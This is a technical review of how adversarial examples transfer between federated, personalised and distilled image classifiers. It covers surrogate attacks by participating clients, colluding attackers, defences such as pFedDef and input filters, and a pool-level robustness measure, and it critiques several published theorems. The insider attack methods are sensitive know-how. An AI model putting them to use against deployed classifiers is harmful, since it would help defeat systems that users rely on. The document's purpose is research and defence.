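A federated model is harder to attack than a centralised one when the attacker uses a centralised surrogate. The federated ResNet-50 classified 24% of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 7% for the centralised one. The federated model lost this advantage when the attacker also trained the surrogate by federated averaging, and its accuracy fell to 0.15%.

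Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to models trained in the same way having more similar decision boundaries. Similarity can't be the full explanation, because federated surrogates fooled centralised targets more often than centralised surrogates did, and transfer rates between federated and centralised ResNet-50 models on CIFAR-10 were 98% in one direction and 72% in the other. Federated averaging seems to produce better surrogates, perhaps because the resulting models are smoother, but the study did not measure smoothness.

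The models also differed in their training settings. The federated models used a learning rate of 0.1 without momentum, and the centralised models used 0.01 with a momentum of 0.9. A momentum of 0.9 makes steady updates about ten times as large, which narrows the difference. But Zimmer and Karame found that such settings can greatly change how well attacks transfer, so the table may not isolate the effect of federated training.

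### White-box accuracy

Neither kind of model withstands an attacker who has its parameters, unless its developers used adversarial training. These are the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Centralised: clean | Centralised: white-box | Federated: clean | Federated: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, stopped at 90% | 90.2% | 0.01% | 90.3% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial, stopped at about 80% | 81.2% | 23.3% | 80.1% | 36.4% |
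| Adversarial, full length | 89.5% | 46.1% | 81.1% | 39.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the federated model is more robust when clean accuracy is comparable. With ordinary training, the difference in robustness is four images in 10,000. The difference is larger for the small network, where the figures are 3.7% for the federated version and 1.2% for the centralised version.

The 13-point difference after adversarial training is real, but it depends on comparing the models at 80% accuracy. At that point, the federated model had almost finished learning, whereas the centralised one still had more than eight points to gain. With full training, the centralised model was better on both clean and perturbed images, so a developer who could choose would have no reason to stop training early.

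The same caution applies to the transfer results, because at 90% clean accuracy the centralised ResNet-50 was further from its final state than the federated one. Transfer rates may be different for fully trained models.

### How many clients the attacker needs

In the next experiments, the attackers had only their own data. They trained an ordinary centralised ResNet-50 on it and attacked the federated one:

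| Clients working together, out of 100 | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 57.7% |
| 20 | About 90% |
| 30 | 83.9% |
| 100 | 68.9% |

A surrogate trained on a fifth of the data thus worked better than one trained on all of it. Li and colleagues suggest that a surrogate trained on very little data is inaccurate and its decision boundary differs from the target's. More data brings the boundaries closer until both models are about equally accurate, after which the difference between centralised and federated training matters most. This explains why the transfer rate stops rising, but not why it falls by about 20 points.

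Attackers can avoid this problem by training a federated surrogate, which they do by dividing their data into imaginary clients and running federated averaging among them. The transfer rate then keeps rising with the amount of data and reaches 99% when they have all of it. They don't need to know how the real clients' data was divided, because surrogates trained on the real division and on a random one did about equally well (p = 0.393). The small network showed no such peak. Its transfer rate was about 50% with 20 clients and 57% with all 100.

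Attackers with little data can also improve their surrogate by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet and training it on automatically varied copies of their images. This raised the transfer rate for a single client from around 3% to 36%. The rate reached 48% with two clients and more than 80% with ten. Much of this gain may come from the ImageNet photographs, which anyone can obtain without joining the federation.

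The attackers' share of the data seems to matter more than how many clients they control. When Li and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among only ten clients, a single attacker reached a transfer rate of over 60%, close to the rate for ten attackers among 100 clients. Two attackers among ten clients reached 90%, as did five among 30. In all three federations, attackers needed roughly a fifth of the data to reach 90%. But the total was always 50,000 images, so these tests can't show whether attackers on a much larger dataset would need a fifth of it or only 10,000 images.

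This affects who could carry out the attack. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) study attacks between clients that keep their own models. They object to data-poisoning research that lets the attacker control 10–25% of all clients, which they calculate could mean more than 10 million users in an app like Gboard. The objection also applies to the attack described here if success depends on the share of the data. In a federation of ten hospitals, however, one or two dishonest participants would be enough.

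Attackers who took part in training have an advantage over outsiders. Attacks transferred less well when the surrogates were trained on similar images that were not used to train the federated model, which is consistent with the experiments on disjoint halves of a dataset. Surrogates trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, were ineffective.

Li and colleagues also compared the attack with one that trains its surrogate using the target's answers to queries. Matching one client's data took 500 queries. The query attack did slightly better than the ordinary centralised surrogate, but worse than the federated one at every amount of data.

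### Uneven data and larger federations

The researchers varied how they trained a federated model to find out what makes it harder to attack, and measured the transfer rate from a centralised surrogate trained on all the data. They changed the number of clients, the Dirichlet parameter α (a larger α gives clients a more even mix of classes), the number of classes each client could hold, and how much the amount of data varied between clients. They also varied how many clients the server averaged in each round, and repeated that test with a surrogate trained on data from only 30 clients.

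The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how consistently one quantity rises with another, on a scale from −1 to 1. A negative value means transfer fell as the factor increased.

| Factor | ResNet-50 | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients sharing the data | −0.63 (p = 0.003) | −0.83 (p < 0.001) |
| Dirichlet α | 0.59 (p = 0.006) | 0.07 (p = 0.76) |
| Classes per client, 10 clients | 0.80 (p < 0.001) | 0.45 (p = 0.009) |
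| Classes per client, 100 clients | 0.76 (p < 0.001) | 0.67 (p = 0.005) |
| Imbalance in amounts of data | −0.44 (p = 0.05) | 0.05 (p = 0.84) |
| Clients averaged per round, surrogate with all data | −0.79 (p < 0.001) | −0.83 (p < 0.001) |
| Clients averaged per round, surrogate with 30 clients' data | −0.71 (p < 0.001) | −0.77 (p < 0.001) |

More clients, fewer classes per client and more averaging were all associated with lower transfer for both networks. The Dirichlet parameter and the imbalance had a detectable effect only for ResNet-50, and the evidence for imbalance is weak. Li and colleagues ran 14 tests and counted a result as significant if p was at most 0.1, so one or two would be expected to pass by chance. The table uses the p-values from their appendix. For the number of clients, their main text gives larger values, 0.03 and 0.01.

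The two null results for the small network don't show that uneven data has no effect on it. The p-values imply that each of these tests used about 20 measurements. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.07 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.4 to 0.5, which overlaps with the range for ResNet-50 (0.2 to 0.8). Rank correlations also don't measure the size of an effect, so a factor that lowered transfer by only one point every time would still get a correlation of −1.

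Each factor in the table may also affect other things. With more clients, each has fewer images and makes fewer updates per round. Very uneven data makes federated averaging less accurate, and some of these models may not have reached the accuracy at which training was supposed to stop. Li and colleagues don't report clean accuracies for the individual models. The transfer rate excludes images that the target already misclassified, but it doesn't correct for differences in margin on the rest.

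The surrogates in these tests were all centralised. A federated model trained on uneven data might be hard to fool in general, or it might be less like a centralised surrogate. The 99.8% transfer rate between federated models with even data makes the second explanation plausible, but the study did not vary how uneven the data was when the surrogate was federated.

### Averaging more clients in each round

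Li and colleagues recommend that developers average updates from more clients per round, since this lowered transfer in all four tests. They attribute the effect to averaging itself, but transfer also fell with more clients per round when the server combined updates using a trimmed mean (which discards extreme values), a geometric median, or Krum.

Krum usually adopts the single update that lies closest to its neighbours, rather than averaging updates. If the experiment used that form, averaging can't be the only cause. Under all the methods, having more clients makes each training step depend less on the peculiarities of any one client. Larger batches have a similar effect in ordinary training, and in Zimmer and Karame's experiments they also tended to go with lower transfer.

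Li and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem about averaged models. Let f₁, …, fₙ be models trained independently on random datasets, let f̄ be the average over all such models, and let x′ be a perturbed input with correct value y. The expected squared error of the average of the n outputs is

E[(y − f̄(x′))²] + (1/n) E[(f̄(x′) − f(x′))²].

The second term shrinks as n grows, so the expected error falls. But the theorem applies to the averaged outputs of independent models, whereas federated averaging averages the weights of clients that restart from shared parameters in every round. The first term also doesn't depend on n, so if a perturbation fools f̄, adding models won't make the average correct.

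### A theorem about the lower bound

A second theorem compares federated with centralised training. It concerns R, the cosine between the loss gradients of the federated and the centralised model. With the expectation written as an average, the theorem is

average of R ≥ 2μ(γ + T − 1)‖θ*‖² / (4κ(B + C) + D).

Here θ* stands for the centralised model's parameters and T for the total number of training steps. The constants μ, κ and γ describe the curvature of the loss and the training schedule, and D depends on the starting point. The remaining terms are

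B = Σ pₖ²σₖ² + 6LΓ + 8(S − 1)²G² and C = 4S²G²/K,

where S is the number of steps that a client takes per round, K the number of clients averaged, and G a limit on the length of the gradients. Client k has weight pₖ in the average and noise σₖ in its gradients, and L is another limit on curvature. Γ measures how uneven the data is. It is the lowest loss that one model can reach on all the data, minus the average of the lowest losses that separate models could reach on each client's data.

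Li and colleagues argue that more uneven data increases Γ, which lowers the right-hand side and so reduces transfer. This doesn't follow, because the right-hand side is only a lower bound. Suppose the theorem guarantees a cosine of at least 0.4 for even data and at least 0.2 for uneven data. The true cosines could still be 0.5 and 0.9. To prove that uneven data reduces transfer, they would need an upper bound that falls as Γ rises. Their comparison of federated and centralised targets has the same flaw.

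The bound also changes in the wrong direction when the server averages more clients, because a larger K makes C smaller, which raises the bound. In the ResNet-50 experiment, each client took 50 steps per round (five passes over 500 images in batches of 50). The terms that contain G² then add up to about 29,200 G² for one client per round and 19,300 G² for 100, so the bound rises by up to 51%. If a higher bound meant more transfer, averaging more clients should have made the attack more successful, but in the experiment it made the attack less successful.

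The theorem can't be correct as it stands, because the bound grows without limit as training continues, while a cosine can never exceed 1. The mistake is in a step of the proof that assumes

l(θ′) − l(θ*) ≥ ‖θ′‖ · ‖θ*‖,

where θ′ is the federated model's parameters and l is the loss. If federated training works perfectly, θ′ equals θ* and the left side is zero, but the right side is the squared length of θ*. The proof also covers only a simple quadratic model whose loss has a single minimum, which is far from a ResNet-50. The case that uneven data reduces transfer therefore rests on the experiments alone.

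### Why output-averaged members gave a null result

Andreina and colleagues found that dividing the data unevenly among separately tuned members made no significant difference to robust accuracy. The federated experiments found that uneven data lowers transfer, clearly for ResNet-50 and less consistently for the small network. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Output-averaged members | Federated model |
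|---|---|---|
| What the system averages | Probabilities of 3–7 finished members | Clients' weights, in every round |
| Unevenness | α = 0.9, compared with even shares | A range of α, and limits on classes per client |
| Surrogates | Several, with the Common Weakness attack and two related ones | One centralised network, with PGD |
| Clean accuracy | One to three points lower with uneven shares | Training stops at a fixed accuracy |
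| Measure of success | Share of all predictions that stay the same | Transfer rate among images both models first got right |

The most important difference is probably how uneven the data gets. Members rarely lack a class at α = 0.9, but Li and colleagues went as low as two of the ten classes per client, and limiting the number of classes lowered transfer in all four of their tests. This fits the earlier argument that missing classes should matter more than a moderate difference in class mix.

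Output averaging largely cancels the members' biases towards their most common classes. Weight averaging in federated training could add a separate effect, because a biased client changes the shared parameters from which the other clients continue training. Uneven data can therefore change which features the shared model learns, even if the clients' biases cancel in the end.

The findings may not conflict at α = 0.9. The null result rules out changes of more than about five points in robust accuracy, and the federated correlations don't show how much transfer changes near α = 0.9. To compare the two systems directly, researchers could train both on the same division of the data at several values of α, stop them at equal clean accuracy and attack both from the same surrogates. Some of these surrogates should be federated models trained on uneven data. If nearly all the adversarial examples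 made with those federated surrogates fool the shared model, uneven data protects it only from attackers who train their surrogates in the ordinary way.

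## Attacks between clients with different models

The former participants in Li and colleagues' experiments had to train a surrogate because the application hid the shared model from them. If each client keeps its own model, an attacker can use that model as a surrogate from the start. *pFedDef* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of spam filters. A client could search for a message that gets past its own filter, then send it to everyone else. The search would run on the client's own machine after training, so neither the server nor the other clients could detect it.

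### Forty clients, three arrangements

Kim and colleagues simulated 40 clients with CIFAR-10 images. They assigned each class to one of three groups, then divided each group among the clients in random proportions from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.4. The clients therefore differed mainly in their mix of classes. They compared three arrangements:

- All clients use one shared model from federated averaging.
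- Each client trains alone on its own images.
- Each client has a personalised model, built from parts that all the clients train together.

One client then ran ten steps of PGD on its own model, with an ℓ2 budget of 4, and sent the results to another. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this budget is more than twice the longest change that a limit of 8/255 per pixel allows. The revised version of the study, *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023), gives these results:

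| Arrangement | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attacked as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Personalised models | 76% | 13% | 17% |
| Training alone | 38% | 33% | 87% |

Clients that trained alone misclassified most images even without an attack, so the last column, where they look almost immune, overstates their robustness. Compared with personalised models, their absolute accuracy was 20 points higher under attack but 38 points lower on clean images.

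Clean accuracy is also measured on the victim's own test images, while accuracy under attack is measured on perturbed images from the attacker's data. A victim that has seen few ships may misclassify the attacker's ship photographs even when they are unmodified. The drop in accuracy therefore overstates the damage done by the perturbation, probably most for clients that trained alone. Isolating that damage would require the victim's accuracy on the attacker's unmodified images, which is missing.

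Training alone helped much less on other data. With 50 clients and CIFAR-100, clients that trained alone were 29% accurate on clean images and 4% under attack, compared with 34% and 3% for personalised models. In the 2022 version, Kim and colleagues also used film ratings from the MovieLens website to sort users into five groups. Clients that trained alone were 59% accurate on clean data and 12% under attack, compared with 64% and 10% for personalised models. On both datasets, training alone lowered clean accuracy by five points and raised accuracy under attack by one or two.

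### Boundary distance and gradient alignment

Kim and colleagues explained these differences by measuring how similar the clients' models were. One measure, which Tramèr and colleagues had used on digits, is the gap between the models' decision boundaries in the direction of either an adversarial example or the nearest image of another class.

For CIFAR-10, the average difference in boundary distance along the adversarial direction was 49.7 for clients that trained alone, 10.0 for personalised models and, necessarily, zero for one shared model. The attack results follow the same order, but the sizes of the differences are puzzling. An attack with a budget of 4 should rarely cross a boundary that lies 10 farther away than the attacker's, yet personalised models in the same version of the study kept only 10% accuracy. If the budget and the distances use the same scale, a minority of images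 with very distant boundaries probably accounts for most of the average. A better predictor of transfer would be the share of images for which the difference is smaller than the budget.

The order only partly held on MovieLens. The boundaries of personalised models were farther apart in the direction of ordinary data than those of clients that trained alone (4.63 compared with 2.65).

The other measure, gradient alignment, compares two models' loss gradients on the same image. On the study's scale, a lower value means the gradients are more alike. Gradient alignment indicates whether the attacker's first step also harms the victim, while boundary distance indicates how far the attack has to go. A short perturbation transfers reliably only if the models are similar on both measures. Alignment at the original image matters less over longer distances, as shown by the ImageNet networks that had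 similar boundaries but nearly orthogonal gradients.

### What a personalised model keeps private

The personalised models come from a method called FedEM, which Othmane Marfoq, Neglia and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Multi-Task Learning under a Mixture of Distributions*, designed for clients whose data is a mixture of a few underlying distributions. With three distributions, the clients jointly train three component models, and client c predicts with

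h_c(x) = π₁h₁(x) + π₂h₂(x) + π₃h₃(x),

where the weights π belong to that client and add up to one. A round of training works like this:

1. The server sends the same three components to the clients.
2. For each of its images, a client estimates how likely each distribution is to have produced it. The estimate is proportional to the component's current weight times the probability that the component gives the correct class.
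3. The client averages these estimates over its images to get its new weights.
4. It trains each component on its images, counting each image in proportion to the estimate for that component.
5. The server averages each component across clients.

Each client runs an ensemble that averages the outputs of three members, and every participant receives all three. An attacker therefore lacks only the victim's averaging weights, which amount to two unknown numbers. Kim and colleagues call this a grey-box setting, but it is close to a white-box one.

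An attacker could succeed without knowing the victim's weights. If a perturbation makes all three components rank the same wrong class above the true one, every weighted average of them does too, so it fools every client. An attacker could also estimate the weights. Marfoq and colleagues let a new client join after training by keeping the components fixed and choosing the weights that best fit its data. Anyone with the components and some images like the victim's could do the same. The attack in the table used only the attacker's own mixture, so 13% is a generous estimate of what personalised models would keep against a participant who attacks the components.

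How well the simple attack transfers depends on the components as well as the weights. To simplify, suppose that a client averages the components' scores, and that their margin gradients have length 1 and a cosine of r with one another. For an attacker with weights a and a victim with weights b, the cosine between the two clients' gradients is

(r + (1 − r) a·b) / √[(r + (1 − r) a·a)(r + (1 − r) b·b)].

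Suppose the attacker's weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the victim's are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The cosine between their models' gradients is 0.26 if the components' gradients are orthogonal, but 0.70 if r = 0.5. Clients with very different data can therefore have similar gradients, because the same components contribute to both models.

### Clients that work together

Attackers can pool their models as well as their data. Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to three attackers, each with a model identical to one of the three components. The attackers perturbed the same image separately and averaged the perturbations. The attack succeeded more often against ordinary personalised models as more attackers joined.

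Differences between clients now help the attackers. Suppose that the components' gradients are orthogonal and the victim's weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The table compares perturbations of equal length, as a percentage of the effect that the same length would have if the attacker held the victim's exact model:

| Surrogate | Effect on the victim's margin |
|---|---|
| The victim's main component | 98% |
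| Either of the other components | 12% |
| The average of all three | 71% |

A lone attacker whose data differs from the victim's has the weak surrogate in the middle row. Three attackers with different data can attack any client reasonably well without knowing which component that client relies on.

Averaging finished perturbations also wastes part of the attackers' budget unless they scale the result up. Three orthogonal perturbations of length 4 have an average of length 2.3, and under the linear account, scaling that average up to 4 would make it 1.7 times as effective. Running PGD on the average of the three models would also let the attackers adjust the direction at each step.

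### Adding adversarial training

Adversarial training was already the main defence for federated models. Zizzo and colleagues introduced a version in which each client mixes adversarial examples into its training images and the server averages the updates as usual. With 51 clients, their shared CIFAR-10 model was 70.3% accurate on clean images and 35.6% accurate under PGD at 8/255. An adversarially trained centralised model reached 75.2% and 38.6%.

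Kim and colleagues' defence, pFedDef, uses FedEM to train personalised models on datasets that include adversarial examples. Every ten rounds, each client makes new adversarial examples on its current model and puts them into its dataset. The intended share of adversarial examples was 15%, but some devices may lack the battery or computing power to produce that many. Clients with spare capacity make up the shortfall, in proportions meant to give each component its intended share.

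The table gives CIFAR-10 results from the 2022 version. The outside attacker used a separately trained model whose training data had a different distribution:

| Training | Clean | Attack by another client | Attack from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, ordinary | 81% | 0% | 15% |
| Personalised, ordinary | 84% | 10% | 23% |
| Alone, ordinary | 52% | 38% | 36% |
| Shared, adversarial | 74% | 26% | 69% |
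| Personalised, adversarial (pFedDef) | 74% | 42% | 60% |
| Alone, adversarial | 46% | 30% | 31% |

Under attacks from other clients, pFedDef was 16 points more accurate than a shared model with adversarial training, at the same clean accuracy. The shared model was nine points more accurate under attacks from outsiders. The comparison under insider attacks is not quite even, because an insider has the exact parameters of a shared model but attacks a pFedDef client using a different mixture from the client's own. An attack on all three components would show how much of the 16-point gain comes from robustness and how much from the attacker not knowing the two numbers that set the client's mixture.

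The collusion test gives some evidence that pFedDef's robustness is real. Unlike ordinary personalised models, pFedDef models did not become easier to fool as more attackers took part. This is the result one would expect if adversarial training strengthened every component, though averaged perturbations are a weak test of whether it did.

pFedDef also improved robustness on CIFAR-100, but the gain was smaller in absolute terms. It kept 16% accuracy under attack by other clients, compared with 7% for the shared model with adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 35%, compared with 37% for the shared model.

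### When sharing is worth the exposure

Sharing lets clients learn from one another's images, but it also gives each participant a better surrogate for attacking the rest. Which arrangement is best depends on how often attacks occur. If attackers supply a share q of a client's inputs and all mistakes are equally costly, the client's overall accuracy is

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · accuracy under attack.

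By the 2023 figures, one shared model gives the most correct answers when q is below 57%, personalised models are best between 57% and 66%, and training alone is best above that. Personalisation does better in the 2022 figures, because personalised models were also slightly more accurate than the shared one on clean images. With those figures, ordinary personalised models are best until q reaches 24%. Above that, pFedDef is best, and it does better than training alone even if every input is an attack.

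Few systems receive adversarial inputs that often, so the calculation favours sharing. But mistakes are seldom equally harmful. The sender of a fraudulent message needs to fool a filter only once, so a client that cares mainly about such messages should give accuracy under attack a weight much greater than q. Personalising the models does not by itself ensure this accuracy. *Towards Robust Personalized Federated Learning* (Fan and Chen, 2026) reports that common personalised methods are more vulnerable to transfer attacks than centralised training.

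Clients can also train the shared model further on their own data, which gives each client something between a shared model and a separate one. When Kim and colleagues did this after federated adversarial training, the clients' models became less alike and accuracy under attack rose steadily. Clean accuracy rose at first, then fell as the models overfitted. The effect was small for pFedDef, whose models already differed.

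### A bound based on class distributions

The trade would be less severe if attacks transferred poorly between clients with different data. Xiong and colleagues tried to prove that they do, for a variant of federated averaging called FedProx. In each round, a FedProx client minimises its own loss plus

(μ/2) · ‖w − wᵗ‖²,

where w is its parameters and wᵗ those of the latest shared model. The penalty stops clients from moving too far from the shared model, but each can keep the version that it has trained on its own data.

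Let A be the attacker, V the victim and x′ an adversarial example made on A's model. The theorem concerns the gap between their losses on x′ and states that

|L(w_A; x′) − L(w_V; x′)| ≤ ιη |Σ_c (p_V(c) − p_A(c))| + Σₗ bˡGₗ.

Here p_V(c) and p_A(c) are the shares of class c in the two clients' data, η is the learning rate, and ι bounds how fast the loss changes with the parameters. The last sum runs over the training steps in a round, and Gₗ is the attacker's largest gradient l steps before the final step. The constant b simplifies to 1 + η(γ − μ), where γ bounds how fast the gradients change.

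The statement needs two corrections. Class shares add up to one for each client, so the first sum is always zero unless the absolute value is taken class by class. The proof also multiplies the two terms instead of adding them. The corrected bound is

ιη · Σ_c |p_V(c) − p_A(c)| · Σₗ bˡGₗ.

This bound is zero when the clients have the same mix of classes, which would mean that their losses are identical. Real clients hold different photographs, so their models would still differ. The bound doesn't include this difference because the proof assumes that each class's images have the same distribution at both clients and leaves out random variation between samples.

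Xiong and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better between clients with similar data. The bound supports this only for clients with very similar data. If it limits the gap between the two clients' losses to 0.1 and the attacker's loss on x′ is 5, the victim's loss is at least 4.9 and the attack almost certainly transfers. If the limit is 10, the gap could be anything from 0 to 10, so the attack may transfer just as well. An upper bound that grows with the difference in data therefore doesn't prove that transfer falls. Li and colleagues' argument about uneven data had the opposite fault, since it relied on a lower bound that shrinks.

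The bound can also grow so quickly that it rules out almost nothing. With the paper's learning rate of 0.01, γ − μ = 10 and equal gradients throughout, the last sum is about 138,000 times the size of one gradient after 100 training steps.

A large gap between the attacker's loss and the victim's does not always mean that an attack failed. If the attacker's loss is 3 and the victim's is 8, the gap is 5, but the victim's model is more confidently wrong than the attacker's.

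### Measured transfer between FedProx clients

The experiments give better evidence than the theorem. Xiong and colleagues trained VGG11 and the larger WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, with 10 or 100 clients and Dirichlet parameters of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Attack success fell sharply as the distance between the attacker's and victim's parameters grew. The gap in transfer also tended to grow with the difference in class mix, with rank correlations above 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other.

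These correlations did not lead to useful protection. At a budget of 8/255, each of four attacks designed to transfer left ordinary FedProx models with less than 1% accuracy, for both networks and both datasets, with even and uneven data. FedProx clients start every round from the same parameters, and the differences that develop before the next round were evidently too small to stop an attack.

Xiong and colleagues then added adversarial training and a filter at the input. The filter writes each image as a matrix product UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the image's singular values, a list of numbers that give the strength of its component patterns. It multiplies these values by factors learned during training, so that the model can weaken patterns that attacks exploit. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the four attacks:

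| Dataset and network | Even data: adversarial training | Even data: with filter | Uneven data: adversarial training | Uneven data: with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 78.0% | 79.9% | 45.1% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 78.2% | 82.5% | 45.7% | 54.1% |
| SVHN, VGG11 | 42.9% | 45.6% | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 54.9% | 56.5% | 23.2% | 25.0% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement, and the filter adds one to eight points. Uneven data lowered accuracy by 16 to 33 points under attack, compared with 2 to 11 points on clean images. If having different data made attacks transfer less, that benefit was therefore much smaller than the harm to adversarial training. The clients with uneven data also trained for three passes over their data per round instead of one, which may account for part of the drop.

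Kim and colleagues found the opposite: their adversarially trained shared model became less robust to attacks from other clients as the data became more even. The two studies used different attacks and measures of unevenness, so it is hard to say which result would hold more widely.

All four attacks relied on transfer, so these results provide little evidence about an attacker who has the victim's parameters. The filter also needs to be tested against an adaptive attack. Gradients through a singular value decomposition become unstable when two singular values are close, which could mask a weakness. The filter is simple to copy because it has at most 32 factors for each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image. A client that takes part in training learns such factors and could run PGD through its own filter before attacking other clients.

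## Pools of models that learned from the same teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make small models more capable, and many developers rely on the same few teachers. The students run as separate systems, as do federated clients that keep their own models, but unlike those clients, the students have never trained together. If they pick up the same weaknesses from their teacher, an attacker could defeat many of them with a few inputs.

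*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this risk by counting how many different perturbations an attacker needs to defeat a given share of the models in a pool.

### Systemic adversarial robustness

Take one input x and a perturbation budget, and let C(x′) be the set of models that a perturbed input x′ fools. For a pool of M models and a target share s, the systemic adversarial robustness, or SAR, is

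SAR(s) = k*/M,

where k* is the smallest number of perturbed inputs whose sets C(x′) together contain at least a share s of the models. A model counts as defeated once any of these inputs fools it. If no collection of inputs reaches the target, SAR is 1 by definition. Low values mean that the models share weaknesses.

Three pools of six models show the range:

| What the permitted inputs can do | Inputs needed for all six | SAR for all six | Inputs needed for three |
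|---|---|---|---|
| One input fools all six models | 1 | 0.17 | 1 |
| One input fools three models, another the other three | 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Each input fools only one model | 6 | 1.00 | 3 |

An attacker who targets each model separately succeeds every time in all three pools, so individual success rates don't distinguish the pools. Transfer rates also don't determine how many inputs the attacker needs to fool every model. Suppose that every successful input fools exactly three of the six models. Two inputs are enough if the models form two separate groups of three, but the attacker needs four if every input fools models 1 and 2 plus one of the other four.

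The rule for unreachable targets makes SAR harder to interpret. If one input fools five models but no permitted perturbation fools the sixth, the whole pool's SAR is 1, the same value it has when every model needs its own attack. SAR therefore depends partly on how robust the individual models are, although Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues present it as a separate quantity.

### The greedy estimate

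Finding k* is a form of the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. With six models this would be easy if someone had all the sets C(x′), but each set becomes known only after an attack has produced x′. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore estimate k* step by step:

1. Search for one perturbation that fools as many of the remaining models as possible. For image classifiers, this means running PGD on the average of their losses.
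2. Count the perturbation, and remove the models that it fools.
3. If it fools none, attack one remaining model by itself. If that fails too, drop the model as unbreakable.
4. Repeat until the attack has defeated enough models or none are left.

This procedure can use more inputs than necessary. Suppose one input fools models 1, 2 and 3, another fools 4, 5 and 6, and a third fools 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first two inputs together fool all six models. The greedy procedure starts with the third because it fools the most models, and then needs both of the others to fool models 1 and 6.

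A theorem limits this waste. Let τ be the number of models the attacker has to defeat, and suppose that each joint attack fools at least a fraction α of the models that the best possible perturbation would fool. The estimate is at most (1 + (ln τ)/α)k*. This is because, when r models are still needed, one of the k* best inputs must fool at least r/k* of them, so each step reduces r by at least a fraction α/k*.

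For six models and a perfect attack, the factor is 2.8. This is a weak guarantee because the estimate can't exceed six anyway, so the theorem rules out no possible estimate once k* is three or more. Nobody can measure α in practice, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also treat the theorem as a guide rather than a certificate.

Weak attacks are the more serious problem. Any attack gives only an upper bound on SAR. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) makes the same point about the robust accuracy of a single classifier. An attack may miss a perturbation that fools five models at once and instead find five perturbations that each fool one model, which makes the pool look diverse.

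The four networks that Abdelnabi and Fritz trained to resist transfer show how large the error can be. Someone who attacked them separately would usually have counted four attacks, but one joint perturbation was almost always enough, which gives the lowest SAR possible for a pool of four.

Even a joint attack can fail if it maximises the average loss. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* warns that attacking the average of several classifiers may be arbitrarily ineffective. Suppose six models each distinguish two classes. One perturbation raises a single model's loss to 20 and leaves the others at 0.1, for an average of 3.4. Another raises every model's loss to 2, which fools all six because each now gives the correct class a probability of only 14%. Maximising the average loss selects the first perturbation, although it fools only one model.

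### Pools of digit classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested SAR on three pools of 20 MNIST classifiers:

| Pool | What differs between members | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | Random start | 98.0% |
| Medium diversity | Also training split, image augmentation and other training settings | 98.3% |
| High diversity | Also architecture | 99.2% |

The first two pools contain only fully connected networks with one hidden layer. The third has four such networks and 16 convolutional networks of several designs. The joint attack was PGD with 40 steps and three random starts. A model counted as fooled if its prediction changed.

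SAR rose with diversity. At a budget of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, the high-diversity pool required far more distinct attacks than the other two, and it kept an advantage at larger budgets. Testing several budgets is good practice. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that a failed attack can look like real robustness when only one budget is tested. A larger budget cannot raise a pool's true SAR, because every smaller perturbation remains available.

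Some of the advantage at 0.05 may come from stronger members. Convolutional networks resisted Tramèr and colleagues' shifted 3s and 7s much better than fully connected ones. If small perturbations can't fool some of the convolutional networks, the rule for unreachable targets raises the pool's SAR even if the remaining networks share every weakness. A fairer comparison would use only images on which an attacker can fool every member of all three pools individually.

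### Why architecture mattered here

This result seems to conflict with that of Andreina and colleagues, who found no significant benefit from varying the architecture of members with separate data (p = 0.204). A larger comparison suggests why the two could differ. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, ran PGD with a budget of 8/255 on 69 ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy. They also trained several versions each of ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a small vision transformer. They reported the logarithm of the transfer rate, averaged over both directions. Converted back to percentages, the typical rates are:

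| What differs between the two models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 69% | 67% |
| Settings such as learning rate and weight decay | 57% | 68% |
| Training regime, such as augmentation or type of supervision | 26% | 31% |

The typical rate between models of different architectures was 15%. These models also differed in their random starts and often in their training, so architecture does not explain the whole reduction. The most important architectural difference was the basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer.

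Andreina and colleagues' ensembles used only convolutional architectures, whereas the high-diversity MNIST pool mixed two basic types. The members of their ensembles were also already trained on separate data, so varying the architecture may have added less. Andreina and colleagues' attacker had only surrogates. The MNIST attacker had every model in the pool, so differences between those models directly made a joint attack harder.

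### Twenty students of one teacher

To test the effect of a shared teacher, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 that was 99.5% accurate on MNIST and used it to label 240,000 images from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits. They then continued training the 20 high-diversity networks on these labelled images. On 1,000 MNIST test images, they tracked how many distinct attacks it took to defeat 17 of the 20 networks (85%).

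That number fell substantially during training, while the success rate of attacks on individual networks barely changed. The networks had come to share more weaknesses, which testing each network alone would have missed.

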